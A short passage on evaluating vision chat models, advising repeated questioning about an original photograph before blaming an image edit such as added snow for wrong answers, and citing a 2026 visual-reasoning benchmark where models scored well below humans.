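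Chat models can also give different answers to the same question about the same picture. Researchers should therefore ask about the original photograph several times before blaming the snow for a wrong answer about the snow scene. This matters most for difficult visual questions. In Guo, Gu and colleagues' *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. On questions like these, a model will often give a wrong answer about the redrawn picture because it couldn't answer the question about the original.
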